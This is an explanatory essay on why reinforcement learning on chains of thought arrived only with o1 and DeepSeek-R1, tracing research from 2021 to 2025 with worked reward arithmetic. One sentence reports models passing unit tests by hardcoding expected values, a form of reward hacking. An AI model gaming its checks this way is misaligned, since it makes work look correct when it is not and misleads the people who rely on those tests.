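# Why AI progress was not faster when its key ideas were already feasible

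## The question and what "feasible earlier" means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out many intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. According to *What exactly are "reasoning" and "thinking" models?* (2025), it scored six times higher on competition mathematics than GPT-4o, the company's ordinary model. Developers trained o1 and its rivals by having the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then adjusting it towards the correct attempts. Researchers had language models, problems with known answers and techniques for training by reward well before 2024. Why did the method take so long to arrive? The same question applies to several other AI advances that, in hindsight, seem to have been possible years earlier.

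In August 2026, in the interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI had not progressed faster already if intelligence produces breakthroughs so readily. His guest, Greenblatt, is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They were debating recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems will do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research better still. Greenblatt's median guess was that once AI systems match the top human experts at this work, four or five years' worth of progress could happen in one. Patel doubted it. He said that plenty of researchers were trying to crack reasoning in 2022, and asked whether they had lacked only the ability to write infrastructure code.

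Greenblatt called the causes "a complicated mix". He thought researchers would have gone faster if they could have run each experiment as soon as they thought of it, and especially if they could have run it without bugs. He also named compute, the amount of calculation a laboratory can do, because a team that can run many large experiments will often get a result even when its code is slightly wrong or its settings are off. Another factor he mentioned was intuition about details, a feel for how to set up and tune a training run. But he did not accept Patel's conclusion. He thought that even if compute helps a great deal, far more labour could still help, especially labour from people with the best intuitions in the field.

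People had been asking an earlier, blunter form of the question since o1 and its successor o3: why did no laboratory train GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 this way in 2022 or early 2023 and build the result into GPT-4? OpenAI was already using human ratings as rewards, and everyone knew that models answer better when asked to go step by step, so combining the two was a small step. OpenAI may have been busy turning its models into products, but that wouldn't explain why nobody else did it. DeepMind had money and ran many unusual experiments in parallel, and plenty of start-ups had reason to try. Perhaps the obvious method fails without adjustments that outsiders don't know about. Or perhaps such delays are normal in machine learning, where a simple idea can take weeks or months of failed runs to get working, and until then nobody can tell whether the idea is bad or the attempt contains a subtle error.

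### How rewarding correct answers works

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A base model is an unreliable assistant; *Teaching AI to reason* calls the output of raw prediction "regularly crazy". But it can do more than its first answers suggest. In 2022 researchers found that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", led models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which helped them solve harder problems.

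Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model makes attempts and the training procedure adjusts it towards the ones that score well. In the version that made chatbots useful, people compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up RL at the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025) that people are rather bad at judging which answer is better and tend, for example, to be swayed by length. With a verifiable reward, a program checks the model's work instead. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, gives as examples an exact-match check on an answer and a unit test, which is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks its output. Such checks are cleaner than human opinion but not foolproof. Douglas mentioned models that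 pass a unit test by writing the expected values straight into their code.

Take a small problem. A cook buys five boxes of twelve eggs and breaks seven; how many whole eggs are left? The model samples four answers, that is, it writes four separate attempts with some randomness in the choice of words. One attempt multiplies five by twelve, subtracts seven and ends on 53. Another stops at 60. A third subtracts first and ends on 25, and the last gets the multiplication wrong and ends on 43. The checking program compares each final number with 53 and hands out rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A common way to turn these into a training signal is to compare each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group of $G$ attempts:

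$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the text of the correct attempt more likely and that of the others less likely. The reward doesn't depend on the intermediate steps, so an attempt that reached 53 by luck would have received the same reward. If all four attempts had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

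The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with this formula, using 16 attempts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek showed the model no human-written solutions during this stage.

The number of attempts per question is a hyperparameter, a setting the researcher chooses rather than one the model learns. Another is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model; DeepSeek set it to three millionths. A third, the clip ratio, limits how much one update can gain from changing the probability of a piece of text. DeepSeek found that too low a value discarded the training signal from many tokens, while too high a value could make training unstable. The formula above doesn't show which value between those extremes is right.

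Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary calculation. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026 model, took somewhat more than a thousand times as many. Laboratories use some of their compute for finished models and some for trying out ideas. The second part, called experiment compute, limits how many ideas a team can test and at what size.

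### Four senses of "feasible earlier"

An advance was feasible earlier if someone who knew what to do could have achieved it with the hardware, data and models of an earlier date. This definition depends on how much we assume that person knows. Researchers have learned a lot since 2020, including how to filter training text and run RL, and Greenblatt believes that a team with today's methods and no more compute than GPT-3 used could train a model somewhat better than GPT-4. If the imagined researcher had all of that knowledge, nearly everything would count as feasible earlier, and the phrase would explain nothing. It is more useful to assume that the researcher has one later idea and the know-how that goes with it, but only the base models of the day.

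Even then, "feasible earlier" covers four different claims. The weakest is that someone had already conceived the idea, which is clearly true of RL on chains of thought. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models after the prediction stage, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It presented the method as a simplified form of earlier work in which models improved by learning from their own reasoning. Some of that work dates from 2022, so by then the ingredients were in print and people were already combining them.

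A stronger claim is that a small demonstration was possible, meaning an experiment that shows at least a modest effect. Greenblatt thinks RL on GPT-3's chains of thought would probably have given "kind of interesting results on math" if a team had scaled it up and done it well. This is an expert's judgement, and he cited no experiment for it in the interview. He also suggested that one might demonstrate everything on a model the size of "Qwen 1B", a small member of Alibaba's Qwen family with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports something close to this. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to answer questions with a search tool and finished well above its untrained score across seven benchmarks. But the base model dates from 2026 and benefited from years of improvements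 in training data. The experiment therefore shows that a model this small can learn this way, but not whether one built years earlier could have.

The same experiment shows how a demonstration can depend on a choice that looks minor. The researchers compared three reward designs, each from three random starting points. The simplest design, which rewarded only exact matches with the right answer, came last every time, even when they measured success by exact matches. The gains came from a reward that gave partial credit for overlapping words, so a team that tried only the simplest design would have seen the method's weakest results.

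An idea that someone could have conceived earlier may also do badly in the easiest available trial. Before training a model to write longer chains of thought, a researcher in 2023 might sensibly have asked GPT-4 to write longer ones and checked whether its answers improved. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports that the original GPT-4 gained little from being told to think for longer, and that better prompts ran into sharply diminishing returns. In hindsight, this was the wrong trial because it tested the model before training had taught it to use long chains of thought. The result would still have discouraged anyone deciding what to work on for the next six months.

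The claim that a strong result was affordable is a separate one, because "interesting results" on school arithmetic would not have amounted to o1. Some evidence favours an early date. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that o1's lead over GPT-4o did not come from much more training compute. In the 2025 interview, Patel recalled Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that laboratories were spending only about a million dollars on the RL stage, while the base model cost hundreds of millions. Patel was quoting from memory, so the figure is rough, but the gap would still be large even if the figure were well off.

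The comparison leaves out the base model that the RL stage depends on. R1-Zero began from a late-2024 base model that already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so it earned rewards from the start. Nathan Lambert, in the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, reports that several sources put the first base models good enough for this training at around 2024. He and Greenblatt can both be right, because Greenblatt's view of GPT-3 was about a demonstration, while Lambert was describing a method that works well enough to be worth adopting. The RL stage was also not small in absolute terms. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts, and allowed each one to run to tens of thousands of tokens.

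The most demanding claim is that the work was worth doing, given what else the same people could have done with their time and machines. Greenblatt remarked that there was "low-hanging fruit" at the time, and a researcher with easy gains within reach has a good reason to leave a fiddly project for later. Douglas gave Patel a related reason for holding back on RL compute. He compared it to a space mission, which may be overtaken by a later one with faster ships if it launches too soon. Similarly, a laboratory wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it pays for a very large run. He was speaking of 2025, when everyone knew that the method worked; in 2022, without that proof, the case for waiting would have been stronger. But this argument justifies delaying only the expensive run, not the small trials by which a laboratory finds out whether it has the right algorithm. If those trials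 were in fact absent in 2022, their absence still needs explaining.

### Patel's argument and the candidate causes

Patel spoke off the cuff, as one does in an interview. Spelled out, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If breakthroughs in AI yield mainly to intelligence, then a field full of capable people will reach an advance soon after it becomes feasible.
2. RL on chains of thought was feasible with much less compute than laboratories had when it finally worked.
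3. Many capable researchers were already trying to make models reason in 2022.
4. The advance came only after a very large growth in compute.
5. So breakthroughs in AI do not yield mainly to intelligence, and the growth in compute was doing much of the work.

He then extends the argument to the future, concluding that a laboratory that suddenly gained a huge number of automated researchers, without a matching increase in compute, would make much less than five years of progress in one year.

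The meaning of premise 2 depends on what "feasible" means. If it means that someone had conceived the idea, premise 2 is plainly true, but premise 1 is then a strong claim, since most ideas need years of work and many come to nothing. If it means that a strong result was affordable, a delay of two years or more in a crowded field would be very odd, but premise 2 becomes hard to establish.

There are five main possible explanations for the delay. The base models of 2022 may have been too weak, solving so few hard problems that there was almost nothing to reward. Bugs and badly chosen hyperparameters may have made a sound idea appear to fail, so teams dropped it. Those who came close may have relied on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that written accounts don't convey, which others would have had to rediscover. Researchers may have had other priorities, since larger base models and products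 offered surer gains. Compute for experiments may have been too scarce for anyone to try enough variants at a scale where the effect would show.

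## Attempts to train language models to reason, 2021 to 2025

Between GPT-3 and o1, researchers published many attempts to make language models reason. In several, they rewarded a model for reaching the right answer, as OpenAI and DeepSeek later did on a much larger scale. Viewed in order, the attempts show what each team already had and which missing piece might explain a weak result.

### A checkable test and the first written steps, 2021

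Much of the work used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI paid people to write. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and ends in a single number, so a program can check the answer. The researchers thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one, but GPT-3 struggled. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the written solutions, and estimated from the results that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times GPT-3's 175 billion, to solve 80% of the problems this way.

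"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) described a way to improve results with less compute than training a larger model. OpenAI researchers briefly fine-tuned a model, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final number. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. With a verifier, the larger model solved about 55% of the test problems.

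The marks depended only on the final answers, so they were already a verifiable reward, but they were used to train only the verifier. The model that wrote the solutions was never trained to make its successful attempts more likely, so the benefit came entirely from choosing among 100 attempts per question. With the smaller model, accuracy began to fall when the verifier chose among more than 400 attempts, which the researchers attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

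In the same experiments, the 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when the team trained it to give its answer directly, without writing out the steps.

Two months later, in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had Google language models of up to 137 billion parameters write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation before each token, so without a scratchpad it has to do a long sum in one go. For addition, the training examples spelled out every digit and carry. Models trained this way to add numbers of up to eight digits solved some nine- and ten-digit sums, and larger models did better. Models trained without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums. On a second task, evaluating polynomials, the largest model saw four examples in its prompt and got 20.1% right with a scratchpad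 and 8.8% without. A smaller model fine-tuned on the task got 50.7% with a scratchpad and 31.8% without.

The drawback was that somebody had to supply the steps, or write a program that could. Nye and colleagues suggested avoiding this by using RL to reward the model for correct answers, regardless of what it wrote in the scratchpad. The central idea of o1 was therefore in print by December 2021. But they also proposed making the reward smaller as the scratchpad grew longer, which would have discouraged the long chains of thought that later models depended on. Their own models could write at most 512 tokens anyway.

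### Steps without training, early 2022

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much worked examples could improve a model's answers without further training. They put eight examples in the prompt, followed by a new question. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of GSM8K when the examples gave only the answers and 56.9% when they showed the steps. The higher score was just above what OpenAI had achieved with a fine-tuned model and a verifier. The largest GPT-3 model they tried improved from 15.6% to 46.9%.

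To test whether the gain came simply from the extra calculation that a longer answer allows, the researchers had models print a row of dots as long as the problem's equation before answering. The models did about as well as they did with no steps at all, and the same was true when they wrote the steps after the answer. The gain also depended on model size, and the version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters did slightly worse with worked steps than without them.

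In the same work, the researchers read 50 solutions in which another Google model, LaMDA, had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but two. This was encouraging for RL, because rewarding right answers would mostly have reinforced good reasoning, at least on problems like these. Large models could now produce attempts, some right and some wrong, and a program could check which were right.

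### STaR, step by step

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Google introduced a training method called the Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a large set of problems with known answers and a handful of worked examples. They used it with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters.

1. The model sees the worked examples and then a new problem. It writes out its steps and an answer, taking the most likely token each time.
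2. A program compares the answer with the known one. If they match, the program keeps the steps and the answer as training text.
3. If they don't match, the model tries again with the correct answer in its prompt as a hint. If its new steps lead to that answer, the program keeps them too, but deletes the hint, so that the text looks like an unaided solution.
4. The researchers take the original GPT-J and fine-tune it on everything the program kept.
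5. The fine-tuned model does the next round of attempts, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

Suppose the model answers 60 to the earlier problem about the cook's eggs. Only successful solutions enter the training text, so without a hint the model would learn nothing from this problem in that round. Given the correct answer, 53, as a hint, it may work backwards and account for the seven broken eggs. Zelikman and colleagues called this step rationalization.

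The results varied widely between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J went from 36.6% with worked examples alone to 72.5%, nearly matching a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size that other researchers had fine-tuned to give answers directly. On GSM8K it went from 3.1% to only 10.7%. Hints made little difference to the GSM8K score, which was 10.1% without them, and supplied only 0.5% of the training problems used. Over the whole run, the model learned from little more than a quarter of the training set because it never found an acceptable solution to the rest.

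Zelikman and colleagues themselves pointed out how close this was to RL. Let $x_i$ be a problem, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ the steps and answer that a model $M$ writes. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the direction that most increases the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p_M(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

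The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a wrong attempt drops out of the sum, just as if it had been discarded. DeepSeek's formula for R1-Zero replaces this 1 or 0 with the advantage $A_i$. For the four attempts at the egg problem, the weights would be 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the equation above, and 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58 in DeepSeek's version, where the negative weights directly make the wrong attempts less likely.

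That difference is smaller than it looks. If the model makes fresh attempts before every update, subtracting the group's average leaves the direction of the update unchanged on average and only makes it less noisy. STaR departed further from later RL in the way it produced and used its attempts:

- It took a single attempt at each problem, and always the most likely one, whereas R1-Zero made 16 random attempts. Zelikman and colleagues did try more random sampling, and it gave worse models. More attempts reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, and the model then learned the wrong reasoning.
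- It trained on text that the model had written with the answer in view. R1-Zero learned only from what it could do unaided.
- It restarted from the original model every round and made many updates on the same batch of text. On GSM8K it ran for 46 rounds in all. DeepSeek kept training the same model for thousands of steps, with new attempts at each.
- The worked examples held the model to a certain style and length. Its solutions usually took as many calculation steps as the human ones. R1-Zero had no examples to imitate, and its attempts could grow far longer.

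*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the core of STaR as building a dataset by sampling and checking, followed by standard supervised fine-tuning. The method was attractive in 2022 because anyone who could fine-tune a model could run it. Even so, the Stanford team had to cap training per round on GSM8K to keep the run from taking too long, and they left a thorough hyperparameter search to others because they lacked the compute. They also found that the method didn't work with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition.

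### More mathematics in the training text

At Google, another team got much higher scores without using any reward. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team made Minerva by continuing PaLM's ordinary next-token training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation. The team preserved the formulas, which earlier web-page processing had often stripped out.

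MATH is a set of about 12,000 school competition problems that are much harder than those in GSM8K. Before Minerva, the best published score on it was 6.9%. PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 8.8%, and Minerva, the same model trained on additional data, scored 33.6%. When the researchers had Minerva write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, the score rose to 50.3%. The same method scored 78.5% on GSM8K. A Minerva with 62 billion parameters scored 27.6% on MATH, about three times the score of the far larger PaLM, which showed that additional data could also make up for size.

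Minerva's developers graded it with a program that extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one, so that $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ counted as the same. The later recipe of RL on mathematics needs this kind of program. By mid-2022, then, one team at Google had a strong mathematical base model, thousands of hard problems and an automatic grader, but it used the grader only to evaluate the model.

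### Rewarding answers against rewarding steps

In November 2022, DeepMind published the most thorough early trial of rewards, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a base model of 70 billion parameters and tested whether it was better to reward final answers or individual steps. To reward final answers, they used STaR's method without the hints and made 96 random attempts per problem, where Zelikman and colleagues had made one. To reward steps, they had people read 1,560 of the model's solutions and mark the first serious mistake in each, then trained a reward model on these judgements. They also trained a reward model on final answers alone, much as Cobbe and colleagues had trained their verifier.

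Training that started from a few worked examples and rewarded only final answers raised the model's GSM8K score from 58.5% to 76.5%. Both scores are based on the model's most common answer to each problem in 96 attempts. Fine-tuning on full human-written solutions gave 77.7%, so the final answers alone were almost as useful for training as the full solutions.

Uesato and colleagues credited the improvement over STaR's 10.7% to their better base model. The two results aren't fully comparable, because STaR's figure comes from one attempt per problem, without a vote. Judged on its single most likely answer, the DeepMind model scored 63.6% after training, and it had many more attempts to learn from than STaR did. But it scored 45.7% on that measure before any rewards, against 3.1% for GPT-J, so most of the gap between the two results existed at the start.

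When the model was rewarded only for final answers, 19.8% of its solutions with a correct answer contained a mistake in the steps, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions. In one example, it calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days. Its solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but still ended on the right number. Rewarding steps reduced these errors. Using the reward model trained on final answers also reduced them, because that model had in practice learned to recognise correct steps.

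Uesato and colleagues' best system combined human solutions, RL with a reward model, and choosing the best of 96 attempts. It solved 87.3% of GSM8K, a record at the time, but RL contributed little of that. A model trained on human solutions, with a reward model to pick its answers, already solved 85.2%, and adding RL on final answers raised this to 85.8%. Someone reading these results in late 2022 would have seen that RL worked, but that the two simpler techniques together made it almost redundant on this test. Scores on GSM8K were already so high that there was little room for RL to improve them. The team studied no other training set because they needed people to judge every step. On a set of easier MATH problems, all their models still got 60% to 70% wrong.

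### Step checking and weak results, 2023 to early 2024

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI took the checking of steps much further by having people label about 800,000 individual steps in solutions by a model derived from GPT-4. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to choose among many solutions to each problem. The first picked a correct solution for 78% of a sample of 500 MATH problems, and the second for 72%. Both scores were far above Minerva's of a year earlier. But Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose solutions. They did not use RL to train the model that wrote them, so their result could not show what RL would have added.

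Other teams did try, and *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) mentions several attempts from 2023. In one, a single round of training on successful attempts raised a code model's score from about 30% to about 60%. In another, the same method helped small models on GSM8K more than larger ones, which would have worried anyone hoping to apply it to the best models available.

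Every team had used different data, models and rewards, so Havrilla and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared three methods directly. They used Meta's openly available Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Expert iteration, the family that includes STaR, samples many solutions and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for learning from human ratings, samples new solutions and adjusts the model in small steps towards successes and away from failures. The third method trains the model on steps labelled good or bad, then asks it for good ones.

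Here are the results on GSM8K when the models had first learned from human solutions. Each figure is the share of problems that the model solved in one attempt.

| Method | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41% | 48% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% |
| PPO, reward for the final answer | 44% | 51% |
| PPO, reward for matching intermediate steps | 43% | 50% |
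| Good and bad labels | 45% | 51% |

All the methods helped a little, and the simplest helped most. PPO, the method most similar to the one DeepSeek later used, added three percentage points. Even after training, the larger model scored lower than PaLM had two years earlier when prompted with eight worked examples. Havrilla and colleagues list GPT-4's score as 91%.

Havrilla and colleagues attributed the small gains to too little exploration, which they named as a major limit on the whole approach. Besides scoring single attempts, they measured how often at least one of 96 attempts was correct. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that figure was already 84% before RL, and expert iteration raised it only to 88%. During RL it levelled off early. The models mostly became more reliable at solutions they could already find, and hardly explored beyond them.

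The paper by Havrilla and colleagues came out in March 2024, six months before o1. The number of samples does not explain why its results differed from those of R1-Zero. Havrilla and colleagues needed up to about a million samples, and DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero used about 5.3 million, only about five times as many. But the models in the earlier paper were much weaker, and the problems needed at most eight short steps, so a model had little to gain from writing at length. The result was evidence about RL on these models and problems, though a reader could reasonably have taken it as evidence about RL on reasoning in general.

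### What is known of OpenAI's own work

None of this shows what OpenAI was doing in private. The firmest evidence of that is its author lists. Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju, Łukasz Kaiser, Jerry Tworek and Mark Chen co-wrote the 2021 paper on verifiers, and all of them are in the company's credits for o1. So are Lightman and Jason Wei, the first author of the chain-of-thought paper, who had moved from Google. Some of the same people worked on the problem from GSM8K to o1, so OpenAI did not discover it late.

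Outsiders depend on recollections and reporting for what happened in between. In August 2025, the technology news site TechCrunch published an account titled *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*. It says that Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked in a group called MathGen, which was teaching models to solve high-school competition problems while colleagues launched ChatGPT. He recalled a fairly modest aim, which was to improve models that were not very good at mathematical reasoning. Another OpenAI researcher, Ahmed El-Kishky, described seeing a model notice its mistakes and go back to correct them, which struck him as being like reading a person's thoughts. Both recollections are first-hand, but the researchers gave them after o1's success and while working for the company that sold it.

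According to TechCrunch's reconstruction, OpenAI had a breakthrough in 2023 when it combined a language model, RL and extra computing time for each answer. Inside the company, the breakthrough was called Q* and later Strawberry. In this account, OpenAI then formed a larger team, whose work became o1. OpenAI has not published a technical paper documenting the 2023 result, so its date and importance rest on the reporting.

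If the date is right, about a year of the delay until September 2024 was the time between a first success and a product, and the idea took that much less time to work than the release date suggests. OpenAI would also have had private reasons to expect large gains while Havrilla and colleagues were publicly reporting small ones.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model that December. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's announcement, reports results on that year's AIME competition. AIME problems are much harder than those in GSM8K and have whole-number answers. GPT-4o solved 12% of them on average, while the full o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Nothing since 2021 had produced so large an improvement over a model's predecessor without a much larger base model.

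OpenAI also reported that accuracy kept rising as it used more compute for RL and as it let the trained model think for longer. These trends mattered as much as the score because STaR had eventually stopped improving, and expert iteration on Llama 2 had levelled off after two rounds. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full chains of thought from users.

In January 2025, DeepSeek provided the public demonstration that had been missing. Its R1-Zero model scored 77.9% on the same competition, and the more polished R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as the version of o1 then on sale. DeepSeek released R1 and described how it was trained, and other teams quickly copied the approach.

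R1-Zero's rewards came from automatic checks on final answers and on the format of the output. These were close to the signals that Cobbe and colleagues had used to train verifiers and that Uesato and colleagues had used with STaR's method. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried rewarding individual steps, which many researchers had worked on in 2022 and 2023, but found that the benefits didn't justify the extra computation. R1's training included part of STaR's method. At one stage, DeepSeek collected successful attempts from a model it had trained with RL, then fine-tuned the original base model on them. The largest visible changes since 2022 were in the starting model, the length of the attempts and how long training could continue before it stopped helping.

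Ross Taylor, who had led work on reasoning at Meta, said in 2025 that o1 was essentially what he and Nathan Lambert had been doing two years before, but with better base models and enough ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. This is a competitor's recollection. The published record supports the first half of his claim well, since the reward and the basic loop were in print by 2022. The second half is harder to check, because nobody outside OpenAI can count the ablations it ran, and "enough" could mean anything from a few well-chosen tests to years of work by a large team.

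### What each attempt had and lacked

The scores below come from different tests and different numbers of attempts per problem, so they do not form a single ranking.

| Attempt | Score | Had | Lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | About 55% on GSM8K | Automatic marking of answers | Any reward for the model writing the solutions |
| Nye and colleagues, 2021 | 50.7% on polynomials | Written steps; a proposal to use RL | A trial of that proposal |
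| Wei and colleagues, 2022 | 56.9% on GSM8K | A very large model that wrote its own steps | Any training on those steps |
| Zelikman and colleagues, 2022 | 10.7% on GSM8K | Training on the model's own successes | A strong base model; varied attempts |
| Lewkowycz and colleagues, 2022 | 50.3% on MATH | A strong mathematical model and a grader | Any use of the grader in training |
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | 87.3% on GSM8K | A good base model, rewards and many attempts | Hard training problems; long solutions |
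| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | 78% on a sample of MATH | A model derived from GPT-4; 800,000 step labels | RL on the model writing the solutions |
| Havrilla and colleagues, 2024 | 53% on GSM8K | A direct comparison of RL methods | A strong base model; exploration |
| o1, 2024 | 74% on AIME 2024 | RL that kept improving with more compute | A published recipe |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 79.8% on AIME 2024 | A strong base model, long attempts and a public method | Independence from o1, which had shown that success was possible |

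## Whether the models of 2022 were good enough to learn from rewards

The weakest results of those years came from weak base models. Perhaps nobody could have trained a reasoning model in 2022, however skilfully, because the base models were too weak for RL to work. Informed people disagree about this. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, his interview with Patel, Greenblatt thought RL on GPT-3 could have produced interesting results in mathematics. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, dates the first suitable models to around 2024. The answer depends largely on how often a model succeeds before RL begins.

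### Rewards need some early successes

RL makes a model do more of what it already does now and then. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and makes $k$ independent attempts. They all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With R1-Zero's 16 attempts per question and $p = 0.1$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. With $p = 0.001$ it is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%.

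In the remaining 98.4% of cases, all 16 attempts fail. Every reward then equals the group's mean, so every advantage is 0 and the compute used for the attempts is wasted. The same happens when all 16 succeed, so the model doesn't learn from very easy problems either.

R1-Zero's training run used 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. The table shows what a run of that size would yield for a model whose success rate never changed.

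| Success rate $p$ | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Questions per step with a success | Correct attempts in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 26 of 32 | 530,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 5 of 32 | 53,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1 every two steps | 5,300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 1 every twenty steps | 530 |

There is no sharp threshold for how good a model must be to learn from rewards. Even at one success in a thousand, the model gets a few thousand examples to learn from, and each counts heavily because a lone success among 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.87, against −0.26 for each failure. If those successes come from sound reasoning, the success rate rises and the rewards become more frequent. Up to a point, a team can also make up for a weak model by using more compute to sample more attempts. To get the same 81% chance of at least one success at $p = 0.001$, it would need about 1,700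 attempts per question, a hundred times as many.

Rare successes are often flukes. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing is right about once in a thousand attempts. A model with that success rate may not be reasoning usefully, and RL would then reinforce whatever it wrote before a lucky guess. Zelikman and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when sampling more randomly gave them worse models.

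A single success rate also doesn't show how much success varies between problems. In a varied training set, the model succeeds first on the easy problems, and what it learns from them may help with harder ones. *DeepSeek-R1* reports R1-Zero's progress on the five difficulty levels of the MATH problems. The model quickly reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels, while its accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%. R1-Zero therefore solved more than half of the hardest problems at the start of training, whereas the best published score on MATH before mid-2022 was 6.9%.

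### DeepSeek's attempts with smaller models

DeepSeek first tried its method on two smaller base models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion. The larger was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and didn't become more accurate. DeepSeek then saw large gains with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. It concluded that the success of RL from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and advised other researchers to use large models.

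This doesn't show that the models of 2022 were too weak, because most of the well-known ones, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, were not small. A 7-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's own appendix also did learn. It was Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024. DeepSeek chose it because it came out before o1 and so couldn't have learned from the output of public reasoning models. After about 10,000 updates it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 18.1% of those from 2025. Alibaba's own version, trained to follow instructions, solved 7.9% and 4.6%, and GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 problems.

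Two models of the same size gave opposite results. DeepSeek didn't identify the 7-billion-parameter model that failed or publish its settings, so either poor tuning or a poor base model could explain why that early run failed. The most obvious difference is still that Alibaba had built Qwen2-Math for mathematics.

Another DeepSeek experiment shows that a smaller model can be capable of more than it discovers through RL. The researchers used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned smaller models on them without any RL, a method called distillation. A Qwen mathematics model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9% on AIME 2024 this way. At 32 billion parameters, a Qwen model trained with RL alone scored 47.0% on the same test, while one distilled from R1 scored 72.6%.

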